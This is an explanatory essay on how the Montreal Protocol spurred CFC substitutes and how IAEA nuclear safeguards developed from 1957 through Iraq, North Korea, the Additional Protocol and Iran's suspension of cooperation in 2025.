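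Even a freeze on CFC production changed DuPont's plans. Customers in growing markets would not stick with a product whose supply could not grow, so DuPont saw a cap as the first step towards replacing CFCs. This helps to explain why a treaty that only halved CFC use set off research into replacing them entirely.

Maxwell and Briscoe relied partly on DuPont officials, who told them that expiring patents had played no part in the decision. This is the company's own account, so we should treat it with some caution. DuPont had identified possible substitutes, dropped them, and taken them up again when it could expect people to buy them. The article's statement that producers had identified a number of alternatives by the early 1980s sounds like the popular explanation, but it doesn't mean that those alternatives were ready to use.

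DuPont preferred a phase-out over 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted one within ten, and the company favoured an international compromise over stricter rules at home. It could also bear the risk, since CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. The threat of American regulation explains much of DuPont's position, and that threat arose largely outside the regime. But the regime could offer a world market for the substitutes, which American law could not.

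### From a 50 per cent cut to a phase-out

At Montreal the United States wanted cuts of 95 per cent and the European Community wanted a freeze. They settled on 50 per cent, and within five years the parties had tightened that limit and those on other chemicals. These are the limits for rich countries, as OECD lists them, leaving aside a few essential uses:

| Chemical | First limit agreed | Limit by 1997 |
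|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs | 50% cut by 1998 | Phase-out by end of 1995 |
| Main halons | Freeze from 1993 | Phase-out by end of 1993 |
| Other CFCs | 20% cut by 1993 | Phase-out by end of 1995 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 85% cut by 1995 | Phase-out by end of 1995 |
| Methyl chloroform | Freeze in 1993 | Phase-out by end of 1995 |

The parties used expert panels, which they set up at their first meeting, to decide what had become feasible. People from industry sat on these panels alongside other specialists, and they knew what their firms could do and took ideas back to them. DeSombre gives the example of oil and gas representatives on panels about replacing halons, who changed how their own companies, and eventually the whole industry, fought fires.

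The parties could also act on the advice quickly. Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which normally binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification can take years. But the parties can change the schedule for a chemical already controlled through a faster procedure, called an adjustment. Two thirds of the parties can adopt an adjustment, and six months after formal notice it binds every party, including any that voted against it. Under a change agreed in 1990, the two thirds must include majorities of both developed and developing countries, though in practice the parties have decided by consensus. A company planning a new CFC plant therefore had to consider that the deadline could be brought forward within months, and that its government could not protect it by refusing to ratify.

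Dugoua describes the process as a repeated game in which a modest but binding target forces firms to do research. The research lowers the expected cost of further cuts, and governments then accept targets they would have refused earlier.

In Barrett's ten-country example, cheaper substitutes lead treaty members to cut more but do not bring in more members. Suppose research halves *c*, which sets how fast the cost of cutting rises, from 0.25 to 0.125. A country acting alone then cuts by 80 instead of 40, and each member of a three-country treaty cuts by 240 instead of 120. A fourth country still stays out, because the benefits of joining and of staying out have both doubled. The parties would therefore still need something like the trade restrictions to bring in the rest. Dugoua argues that under other assumptions, falling costs can also make larger memberships possible.

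Much of the pressure on firms came from national laws. The American tax on CFC-11 started at $1.37 a pound in 1990 and reached $5.35 by 1995. By the mid-1990s, many ozone-depleting chemicals in the United States cost three times what they would have without the tax. DeSombre reports that some people credit the tax more than the treaty for the phase-out, but thinks the United States would probably not have adopted the tax without international rules.

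Some of the best substitutes were changes in process rather than new molecules. Electronics companies replaced CFC-113 with water-based cleaning, or changed their production so that circuit boards needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont to sell them a replacement. Patent counts for the fourteen molecules don't include this kind of invention.

Tightening the rules can also put firms off investing. DuPont planned to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, which also do some damage to the ozone layer. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, the company warned that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in substitutes. Congress limited HCFCs anyway in 1990, and the parties added them to the protocol in 1992. But the parties later set the final phase-out in rich countries for 2030, which gave producers decades to earn back what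 they had spent.

### Raising production before a treaty

The protocol measured each country's cuts from its 1986 level. Producers who expect such a rule have a reason to make more beforehand, because a higher baseline gives them a higher limit.

Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, looked for this behaviour in production figures from 1958 to 1987. World output of the two main CFCs had been falling since 1974, but from 1983 it grew by about 6 per cent a year. They lacked figures for individual countries other than the United States, so they compared American producers with all the others in the data, mainly in Western Europe and Japan. They then estimated how many extra tonnes each side made when the other side made one more:

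| Producers | 1958–74 | 1975–82 | 1983–87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Other countries | 1.06 | 1.69 | 1.78 |

Auffhammer and colleagues conclude that as the negotiations approached, American producers became less aggressive and producers elsewhere became more so. They estimate that the net effect was about 200,000 extra tonnes of CFCs in the years before the treaty, roughly 1 per cent of all the CFCs ever made.

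The estimates support this conclusion only weakly. Most of the change outside the United States came in 1975–82, when nobody was yet negotiating limits and foreign producers were taking over markets that American firms had lost. The further rise from 1.69 to 1.78 is small, especially for an estimate based on 30 years of data. The 200,000-tonne figure compares the last period with the first, so it includes the effects of the American aerosol ban as well as any anticipation of a treaty.

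The rush to build capacity in some developing countries is clearer evidence. From 1999 the protocol froze their use of CFCs at its 1995–97 level, so a country that used more in those years could keep using more afterwards. There was a similar problem with halons. In 1996 China asked the Multilateral Fund for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The Fund's executive committee stopped paying for such conversions and decided not to pay for converting or closing any plant built after August 1995.

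### How much was luck

DeSombre thinks ozone depletion was in several ways an easy problem. The chemicals were synthetic and their uses were limited, at least compared with the causes of climate change. Scientists could resolve their doubts more easily than they are likely to on comparable problems. The countries most worried about the damage were also causing most of it, so they could do a lot by regulating their own industries. And the CFC producers, which had the most to lose, also happened to invent the replacements, which gave them a way to profit.

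This luck helps explain why the rules produced substitutes so quickly. If thousands of small workshops without laboratories had made CFCs, the same limits might have led to more smuggling and less research. But most of these advantages already existed in 1981, when DuPont abandoned its research, so they can't explain why it resumed in 1986. By then scientists had found the ozone hole and governments were negotiating limits. The timing of the discovery was also lucky, and had it come later there might have been no treaty in 1987. Yet few factories would have paid five times as much for a coolant because of alarm about the ozone layer. They needed to know that CFCs would run out. The regime therefore created much of the supply of usable substitutes, though it built on decades-old chemistry and had a strong push from American law.

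## IAEA safeguards, 1957 to 1991: learning to account for declared nuclear material

Finding a few kilograms of plutonium in a locked store requires someone to visit the country's nuclear plants. Instruments abroad can't detect it, although instruments in South Korea and Japan could trace CFC-11 to eastern China. In 1957, no international body had people who knew how to inspect nuclear plants, and few governments wanted to let inspectors in.

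Safeguards are the IAEA's measures for checking that states do not use nuclear material and facilities for weapons. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Timeline*, they began at a few facilities and now cover nearly 190 countries. Safeguards need a working inspectorate, and whether the IAEA created that condition for its own success depends on how much of the inspectorate it built and how much it inherited.

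### Inspections before the agency

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Reactors produce plutonium in their fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it. An enrichment plant can raise the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to the roughly 90 per cent usually found in weapons. All these plants also have civilian uses, so inspectors have to find out what happens to the material inside them.

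The United States, Britain and Canada called for safeguards in November 1945, but the UN could not agree on a body to run them. Countries that exported reactors and uranium therefore required customers to promise peaceful use, and some sent inspectors to check. According to *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020), these visits came to include bookkeeping for nuclear material, measurements at the plant and samples for laboratories in the inspectors' home countries. The IAEA later used the same methods, so it did not have to develop nuclear inspection from scratch.

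When Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, he suggested that the nuclear powers contribute material to a common bank for peaceful use. He recommended the plan partly because it could start without the suspicions that any worldwide inspection system would arouse. David Fischer, in *Looking back*, says the plan's chief purpose was to reduce American and Soviet stocks until neither side had enough for a surprise knock-out blow. Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's statute and then worked for it until 1981, says that by 1957 none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind was likely to be carried out soon.

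Eighty-one countries approved the IAEA's statute in October 1956. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* reports that the first work programme provided for only 12 professional staff in safeguards and was vague about what they would do. In June 1958 India, with Soviet support, asked the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, not to set up a safeguards division for the time being. The Board refused by 17 votes to 6, and a month later Roger Smith, a Canadian physicist, became the division's first member.

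In the same year, the United States agreed to supply nuclear plants to Euratom, the nuclear body of the six countries that later grew into the European Union, and to let Euratom inspect them. This kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. It also left the Soviet Union with no reason to help the IAEA, since the agency would not be inspecting West Germany. The American member of the IAEA's Board warned Washington that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished".

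### A research reactor in Japan

The first safeguards were for JRR-3, a small research reactor that Japan was building at Tokai. Japan asked the IAEA for uranium, Canada in effect donated about three tonnes, and the agency sold it to Japan for $35.50 a kilogram. Fischer explains that Canada and Japan wanted to put the statute's safeguards clauses into practice and break the deadlock in the Board. In January 1959, after several days of discussion, the Board approved procedures for this one reactor by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions.

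The procedures fitted into a letter of a few pages, reproduced in the IAEA's *Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency's Supply of Uranium to Japan* (1959). Japan was to send design drawings and report on the uranium every six months. Every fuel element would have a serial number and a weight accurate to half a kilogram, so an outsider could compare the reports with the fuel. Japan also had to report any incident in which it lost more than 150 kilograms. The agency's representatives could measure the material, take samples and see all places and data, but the agency did not plan to send them until the reactor was about to start.

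In February 1962 the Board cancelled the checks against diversion at JRR-3. The IAEA's *Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency's Supply of Uranium to Japan* (1962) records that Japan's holding of this uranium did not exceed the exemption limit in the general rules the Board had by then adopted. The case mattered much more as a precedent than as a protection, since three tonnes of natural uranium is, by the agency's later estimate, less than a third of what a state would need for one bomb.

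### The small-reactor system of 1961

Negotiating every transfer separately would have been slow, so the agency's staff drafted general rules. The Board adopted them in January 1961 over Indian and Soviet opposition. The rules are known as INFCIRC/26, after the information circular that contained them, and the later systems are also known by their circular numbers.

INFCIRC/26 covered reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts, which were mostly for research. The agency could now review a reactor's design, require accounts and regular reports, and send inspectors to confirm that the fuel was still there. Inspectors could also check for a less obvious misuse, putting undeclared uranium in or around the core to make plutonium. But safeguards applied only to particular items, such as a reactor supplied through the agency or one that the states concerned had placed under safeguards. A country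 could run another reactor nearby without inspection. Jennekens, in *IAEA Safeguards*, describes the system before 1970 as depending largely on what recipients of material or equipment accepted for specific projects.

States accepted inspection partly because they wanted the reactors and fuel, and partly because the rules protected them from the inspectors. The state had to approve each inspector and could later withdraw approval. Fischer adds in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that the Director General first had to consult governments informally, so that none would have to reject an inspector openly. The state normally got at least a week's notice, decided where inspectors entered the country and which routes they took, and could send its own officials with them. Röhrlich argues more generally that states adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

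The IAEA made its first inspection in 1962, verifying the design of a research reactor in Norway. That year it also arranged to apply safeguards to three research reactors and a power reactor in the United States, at the American government's invitation. This let the agency test its procedures on plants of different designs. The Americans gave up little, since they already had nuclear weapons and made the material for them elsewhere. The invitation may still have helped politically, because other governments resented that the nuclear powers were exempt.

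### Suppliers hand over their inspections

In June 1963 the Soviet Union changed its position on safeguards, and its representative told a startled Board that his country had always regarded them as the agency's most important task. Fischer thinks the underlying reason was concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. Better relations with Washington after the Cuban missile crisis and regret at having helped China towards a bomb may also have contributed. All of these causes arose outside the agency.

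With both superpowers in favour, the Board extended safeguards to reactors of any size and then, in 1965, replaced the rules with a clearer system, INFCIRC/66. The Board extended this system to reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel fabrication plants in 1968. Inspectors could then follow safeguarded fuel from the factory through the reactor to the plant that separated its plutonium.

The United States also decided to insist on IAEA safeguards in its new and amended supply agreements, except those with Euratom, and Britain followed. According to Fischer, every American partner except Japan objected strongly at first, because they were used to friendly American inspectors and an IAEA inspector might come from a hostile country. But many of their agreements were due for amendment and they still depended on American supplies, so they gave way. Hans Grumm, who later ran the agency's safeguards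 department, writes that most other exporters soon transferred their inspection rights too. The IAEA reported in 1966 that Canada, for example, had handed over agreements with reciprocal inspection.

By mid-1964 the agency had safeguards agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors. By mid-1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 78 reactors and four other plants. Much of this growth happened because a few exporters had power over countries that could not yet make their own reactors and fuel. The threat of losing supplies worked rather like the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty, except that the exporters had this power before the agency existed.

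### All the nuclear material in a country

The NPT, which took effect in 1970, required parties without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The IAEA's statute already allowed this through a clause under which a state could invite inspection of its own activities. The United States had persuaded Thailand to propose the clause at the 1956 conference. Fischer recalls in the IAEA Bulletin that most of those present thought it naive, believing that no nation in its right mind would invite inspection. The agency now carries out its NPT inspections under that clause.

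A committee open to all the agency's members needed 82 meetings to draft the model agreement, INFCIRC/153, which the Board approved in 1971. Inspectors could now check the flow of material through a whole country by comparing one plant's shipments with another's receipts. Under the model agreement, the agency looks for diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so it does not have to prove that missing material went into a bomb. A state that cannot explain a loss may have to answer to the Board and then to the UN Security Council.

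Industrial countries without nuclear weapons won concessions in return. INFCIRC/153 limited routine inspections to "strategic points" agreed beforehand, whereas INFCIRC/66 had not restricted where inspectors could go inside a plant. It also applied safeguards only to nuclear material, no longer to equipment. The agency could now check many more plants but had less freedom inside each one.

Each state had to keep accounts of its nuclear material, and the IAEA would verify them. Japan wanted the agency to check only that a national system was operating, but the United States, the Soviet Union and others insisted that it do more. Under Japan's agreement, published by the IAEA, the agency verifies the national system's findings and also makes independent measurements.

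Japan and five Euratom countries would not ratify the NPT until they knew exactly what inspection would involve. Under the Euratom agreement, Euratom's inspectors would spend more days at each plant than the IAEA's. Japan got similar terms, provided its national system became as effective and independent as Euratom's. The IAEA's negotiators said they had made these arrangements purely on technical and organisational grounds. Fischer calls this a "convenient fiction", because the agency needed the concessions to get the countries to ratify. Both agreements came into force in 1977. Poorer members worried about the cost, and from 1972 they paid a reduced share of the safeguards budget.

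The NPT did not require the nuclear powers to accept inspection, but all five eventually offered some of their plants for it. They could choose which plants to offer and later withdraw them. Carlson and colleagues explain that the offers gave inspectors experience and the nuclear powers some idea of the burden inspection placed on other countries. When money was short, the agency usually cut these inspections first. Still, the Soviet agreement of 1985 was a notable change for a country that had usually treated foreign inspection as a cover for spying.

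### How material accountancy works

Material accountancy means measuring nuclear material at set points and comparing what is there with what the records say. Each plant consists of one or more "material balance areas". At each stocktaking, the operator and the inspectors work out for each area:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 270 kg at the end. The material unaccounted for is 200 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 270 = 30 kg.

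At most reactors the fuel comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can count, so a missing one should be obvious. A reprocessing plant handles liquids and powders, so every figure in the formula is a measurement with some error. The result is rarely exactly zero, even if nobody has taken anything.

To decide how large a loss matters, the agency uses a significant quantity, which is its figure for the approximate amount of material from which a state could make one bomb. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing. A timeliness goal sets how quickly inspectors should detect the loss, and reflects how long the state would need to turn the material into a form usable in a weapon. These are the main values, as Carlson and colleagues give them:

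| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium, separated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |

Fischer notes that the agency's figures for how much material is needed to make a bomb come from a UN study of the 1960s, and that many people think a moderately advanced country could now make one with less. The agency set the frequency of inspections by the amount of material in each plant rather than in the whole country, so a state could have enough for a bomb split between two places and still get few visits, as Iraq did.

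The plant in the example handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent would be 80 kg. The 30 kg unaccounted for could easily be measurement error, but inspectors also could not rule out a real loss of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The problem is worse if inspectors want to be confident of catching a theft. Suppose the 80 kg is one standard deviation and the errors follow a normal distribution. To limit false alarms to one stocktaking in 20, inspectors would have to ignore any loss below about 132 kg. A state that took that much would escape detection half the time. Inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss only if it reached about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

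Taking stock more often helps. About 667 kg passes through the plant in a month, and 1 per cent of that is less than 7 kg, which is below one significant quantity. But a state could still take a little every month. Over a year, random measurement errors would partly cancel out, leaving an uncertainty of about 23 kg, but repeated errors from a badly calibrated instrument would add up, bringing the uncertainty back to 80 kg.

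Real plants can account for their material to within less than 1 per cent. In 1967, when ten inspectors carried out the agency's first trial at a reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York State, less than 0.3 per cent of the material was unaccounted for. The same share of 8,000 kg would be 24 kg, which is still three significant quantities. Carlson and colleagues report that the agency and several states later drew up guidelines for plants so large that accountancy could not detect the loss of one significant quantity over a year.

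Seals and cameras make up for some of this. An inspector who seals a store and finds the seal intact at the next visit has good reason to think the contents are still there. Cameras record movements between visits, and radiation monitors help inspectors interpret the pictures. Inspectors check the seals and cameras regularly to detect a sudden removal, and use the material balance to detect a slow one.

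Accountancy also fails if inspectors don't know one of the figures in the formula. Pakistan's Karachi reactor at first used Canadian fuel, so the agency knew how much went in. Pakistan then began making its own fuel and refused additional checks because its agreement did not mention them. In September 1981 the Director General told the Board that the agency could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel there, or at a reactor in India with a similar problem. He stressed that he was not reporting a breach, but his report put pressure on both governments, and they later accepted extra measures.

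### Instruments, laboratories and staff

States did most of the daily accounting work. They passed laws, set up national authorities, measured their stocks of nuclear material, and sent reports and a questionnaire on the design of each plant to the agency. The agency had to check this information with limited money and instruments.

Member states' laboratories did much of the work of developing safeguards. In the late 1960s the agency brought in outside experts to work out how to safeguard a country with an advanced nuclear industry, and researchers at Karlsruhe in West Germany supplied many of the ideas in INFCIRC/153. By 1970 the agency was contributing more than $100,000 to research contracts, but the countries doing the research, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and West Germany, bore most of the cost. Inspectors gained ways to measure fresh fuel without opening it,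 to recognise spent fuel by the faint light it produces underwater, and to monitor the machines that refuel some reactors while they are running.

The agency finished its safeguards laboratory near Vienna in 1975. It belonged to a network that included national laboratories, which tested their methods against one another. This gave governments some protection against biased results. The network analysed about 480 samples in its first year, and in the 1980s the agency's laboratory alone handled more than 1,000 a year. In large plants, inspectors often had to use the operator's instruments, so they needed ways to check that nobody had tampered with the readings.

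Training came late. The agency held its first course for inspectors in 1969, twelve years after it opened. Fischer's figures show how the whole agency grew, including its work on power, safety and technical assistance:

| Year | Regular budget | Staff | Member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $5.8 million | 465 | 71 |
| 1970 | $12.3 million | 1,081 | 101 |
| 1980 | $78.9 million | 1,597 | 108 |
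| 1990 | $173.7 million | 2,175 | 111 |

Inflation accounts for part of the rise in the budget. Safeguards were a small part of the agency's work at first and cost $354,000 in 1965, about 4 per cent of the regular budget. By 1970, before the NPT agreements came into force, they cost $1.27 million, about 10 per cent.

The international inspectorate is a good example of a regime creating a condition for its own success. It did not exist in 1957, and the IAEA built it under powers in its statute, practising on easy cases before taking on harder ones. Without the agency, exporting countries would probably have developed some of the same methods for their own inspections, but their inspectors could not have given the Soviet Union an independent check on West Germany. Countries' willingness to admit inspectors is a weaker example, because much of it was due to American supplies and the change in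 Soviet policy.

### Only where states had declared material

Inspectors worked from what the state had declared. The accounts of declared plants might show a gap if a government took plutonium from one of them, but they could balance perfectly if it mined its own uranium and processed it in secret plants.

The designers knew this, and even set the timeliness goals on the assumption that a state might have a secret plant ready to process stolen material. INFCIRC/153 also obliged states to declare all their peaceful nuclear material, and it provided for special inspections at undeclared places, which the Board could insist on if a state refused. But the agency never used this power at an undeclared site before 1991. Carlson and colleagues explain that inspectors had no technical means of finding a wholly separate secret programme, and that governments would not accept international police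 roaming their territory. The agency expected national intelligence services to tell it where to look.

Critics and officials argued for much of the late 1970s and 1980s about whether the agency could properly safeguard a large reprocessing plant in Germany or Japan. Fischer, writing in the IAEA Bulletin, calls the preoccupation with material unaccounted for (MUF) "mufomania". He thinks it distracted attention from countries such as Iraq, which was trying to enrich uranium in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

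## IAEA safeguards since 1991: searching for what states had not declared

Inspectors got into those buildings only after an American-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. In April 1991, the UN Security Council asked the IAEA's Director General to oversee the dismantling of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme and gave inspectors much wider access than any safeguards agreement did. They found that Iraq had been developing ways to enrich uranium, had experimented with separating plutonium and had worked on the design of a bomb. One enrichment method used huge electromagnets. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, and few people outside Iraq were looking for it.

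Iraq was a party to the NPT and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. Material accountancy did not detect the programme because it compares a state's records with the material at its declared plants, and most of the programme was elsewhere. In 1986 the agency reported that it had found no sign that any state had diverted a significant amount of safeguarded material. That could be accurate despite Iraq's programme, because the report covered only safeguarded material. The agency could in principle have demanded a special inspection, but Carlson and colleagues point out that it didn't know where to send the inspectors.

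The declared material was not entirely safe either. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from research reactor fuel that the agency inspected. Inspectors normally came every six months, so Iraq could have worked on the fuel for some time before anyone noticed, but the war ended the attempt.

### First declarations in North Korea and South Africa

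A state that accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material starts by declaring what it has. If the state has been running plants for years without inspection, the IAEA has to work out whether its declaration is complete. The agency faced this problem in North Korea and South Africa at about the same time.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces inside the plant. Laboratories can estimate when someone separated plutonium from the americium in it. Reprocessing removes the americium, but more builds up as one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays with a half-life of about 14.3 years. After *t* years,

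americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have given the same date. Instead, they indicated several rounds of reprocessing over about three years, and the plutonium in the waste did not match the plutonium North Korea had declared. Mayhew, in *Proactive or Reactive*, a study of attempts to reform safeguards, calls the evidence of undeclared reprocessing incontrovertible.

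The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not whether grams or kilograms were missing. To find out, the agency asked to see two sites that appeared to store nuclear waste. North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency invoked its right to a special inspection, North Korea refused again, and the Board found it in breach of its agreement.

South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 and was much more cooperative. It had run an enrichment plant without international inspection since the 1970s, so inspectors had to go through years of operating records to check how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced. To see why this is difficult, suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and enriches part of it to 90 per cent. If the waste is 0.30 per cent uranium-235, the plant has made about 458 kg of product. If the waste is 0.35 per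 cent, it has made only about 403 kg. A mistake of 0.05 percentage points in the waste figures could hide about 50 kg of uranium-235, or two significant quantities.

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The agency then examined the weapons programme as well, visiting its sites and interviewing people who had worked on it. It found no sign that South Africa had kept anything back. But this examination depended on a government that wanted to be believed and opened its files. North Korea kept inspectors out of two waste stores, even though they had better scientific evidence there than they had ever had in Iraq.

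### What Programme 93+2 changed

The IAEA now had to check whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. In February 1992 its Board reaffirmed that the agency could demand special inspections anywhere in a state with full safeguards, and decided that states should hand over the designs of new plants much earlier. In 1993 the agency's advisory group on safeguards suggested routine environmental sampling, and the Board launched a two-year programme, which became known as Programme 93+2, to develop this and other ideas. Governments wanted results in time for the 1995 NPT conference.

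The agency's staff divided the measures according to whether existing agreements already allowed them:

| Measure | What it adds | New legal authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental samples at declared plants | Traces of work the state has left out | No |
| Analysis of all information relevant to safeguards | Contradictions between a state's reports and other evidence | No |
| Unannounced inspections | Less time to hide misuse | No |
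| Wider declarations | A picture of nuclear plans, manufacture and trade | Yes |
| Access beyond declared plants | A chance to check suspicious places | Yes |

In environmental sampling, inspectors usually wipe a surface with a cloth and send the cloth to a laboratory. Enrichment and reprocessing scatter particles too small to see, and cleaning rarely removes them all. If a state says it has enriched uranium only to 5 per cent and a laboratory finds a particle at 60 per cent, the state has to explain the difference, though it may have a good explanation. When inspectors found highly enriched particles in Iran in 2003, Iran said they had come in on second-hand equipment, and the agency later found this largely consistent with the evidence. A sample also cannot show how much material someone made.

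Sampling works only where inspectors are allowed to go, so they also need clues about where to look. These come partly from satellite images, which the agency buys from commercial suppliers, and partly from governments' intelligence services. The agency has to check this intelligence carefully because the governments that supply it have their own interests. In March 2003, shortly before the United States invaded Iraq, the agency told the Security Council that documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries.

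These methods are now routine. In 2025 the IAEA took nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also continued its older work, carrying out nearly 3,000 verifications on the ground and checking more than 24,000 seals.

### The Additional Protocol

A committee of the Board drafted a model agreement for the measures that needed new authority, and the Board approved it in May 1997. It is called the Additional Protocol because states can add it to their existing safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it declares much more, including its uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit places beyond the declared plants, usually with 24 hours' notice, whereas under the 1961 rules states normally got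 at least a week.

Some governments wanted the protocol to be compulsory, but Mayhew explains that the others insisted on making it voluntary so that the Board would approve it. The concession was probably necessary, but it let the states that most needed the extra inspection refuse it. Carlson and colleagues counted 136 states with a protocol in force in 2020, and the number has since passed 140. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have nuclear facilities but have long declined to adopt a protocol. Iran signed one in 2003 but has never ratified it.

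The agency offers states two incentives to adopt a protocol. It can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the state has a protocol and the agency finds neither diversion of declared material nor signs of undeclared activity. It can then reduce some routine inspections, which saves the agency money and means fewer visits for the state. These incentives are modest compared with keeping a market open under the Montreal Protocol, and a government that wants to hide a weapons programme would hardly accept a protocol to get them.

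### Assessing the state as a whole

Before the 1990s, inspectors planned most of their work plant by plant, so countries with similar plants would get much the same checks, however much each was hiding. The agency now begins by working out how each state could obtain material for a bomb, then directs its inspections at the steps involved. For instance, a country with power reactors but no known reprocessing plant might build a secret one and feed it spent fuel. Inspectors can track the fuel and look for purchases, buildings or traces that suggest such a plant exists.

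This approach requires much more judgement than counting fuel assemblies. In 2012 several governments objected that the staff had not properly explained it or asked the Board to approve it formally, and that it could lead to subjective and politically motivated conclusions. Their concern was reasonable, because a conclusion that combines trade data, satellite images and another government's intelligence may be much harder for a state to challenge than a material balance, which an operator can check. In 2014 the agency's members agreed that the agency must keep within existing safeguards agreements and consult each state about the approach used there.

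### Why failure led to reform

The IAEA had the legal right to look for undeclared material long before it learned how. Mayhew concludes that the reforms of 1991 to 1997 were reactions to Iraq and North Korea rather than attempts to anticipate the next problem. Governments seem very unlikely to have accepted the Additional Protocol without the shock of Iraq. Some other changes might have come anyway, since delegates to the 1990 NPT conference had already drafted recommendations for stronger safeguards, although the conference did not formally adopt them.

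Mayhew gives three reasons why the shock produced reform. Governments agreed the old system was inadequate. They kept most of the discussion on technical and legal questions, even in the committee that drafted the protocol. The agency's staff also consulted them constantly, which gave them a sense of ownership. Mayhew thinks these factors reinforced one another and that consultation may have mattered most.

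The agency had also spent two decades training inspectors and working with national laboratories before the violations of the 1990s came to light, and Carlson and colleagues think it fortunate that it had that time. If the IAEA had still been the small office of 1960, the same discoveries might have led governments to give up on international inspection. In Iraq, the Security Council let inspectors try out environmental sampling on a scale that no government would have accepted voluntarily.

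Mayhew regards the later work of combining the old and new inspections as partly proactive, because the agency's staff saw, without a new scandal to prompt them, that running both in full would cost too much. Momentum from the protocol helped them, and most governments welcomed the prospect of savings.

Not every failure produced a reform. In 2004, after investigators had exposed a Pakistani-led network that sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, the United States proposed another committee to strengthen safeguards. The Board set it up in 2005, and it ended two years later without agreeing on any recommendations. Mayhew classes this committee as a proactive attempt, but it too followed alarming discoveries. It lacked the agreement among governments that had existed after the discoveries in Iraq. There are too few cases to say exactly how much agreement a reform needs.

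The ability to search for undeclared work is a condition the regime created, though with a lot of help. The IAEA lacked it in 1991 and built it through its own programme and a protocol that its Board approved. But a war and the Security Council had exposed the weakness, and member states supplied much of the technology and intelligence.

### Losing access in Iran

Iran applied its unratified protocol for some periods, most recently until February 2021. That month it also stopped applying the rule, adopted after the discoveries in Iraq, that a state must submit design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear plant. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the Board, describes Iran as the only state with significant nuclear activities and full safeguards that does not follow the rule.

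Inspectors kept visiting Iran's declared plants while also investigating undeclared sites. An IAEA report of May 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, quotes the Board's earlier complaint that important questions remained open despite numerous exchanges since 2019. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and activities breached its safeguards agreement.

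That same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. The visit never took place, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency maintains that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

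When the strikes began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. If all of it were at 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven of the agency's "significant quantities" of 25 kg each. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, has likewise said that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one, as the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran would have to enrich the uranium further to reach the usual weapons grade.

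For a few months Iran and the IAEA seemed to be restoring inspection. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, and the IAEA (2025) reported in November that inspectors were back at many of the undamaged plants. But they did not get into the bombed ones. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on the uranium stock, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Its foreign minister said the resolution had disrupted cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, though the IAEA said Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement before then.

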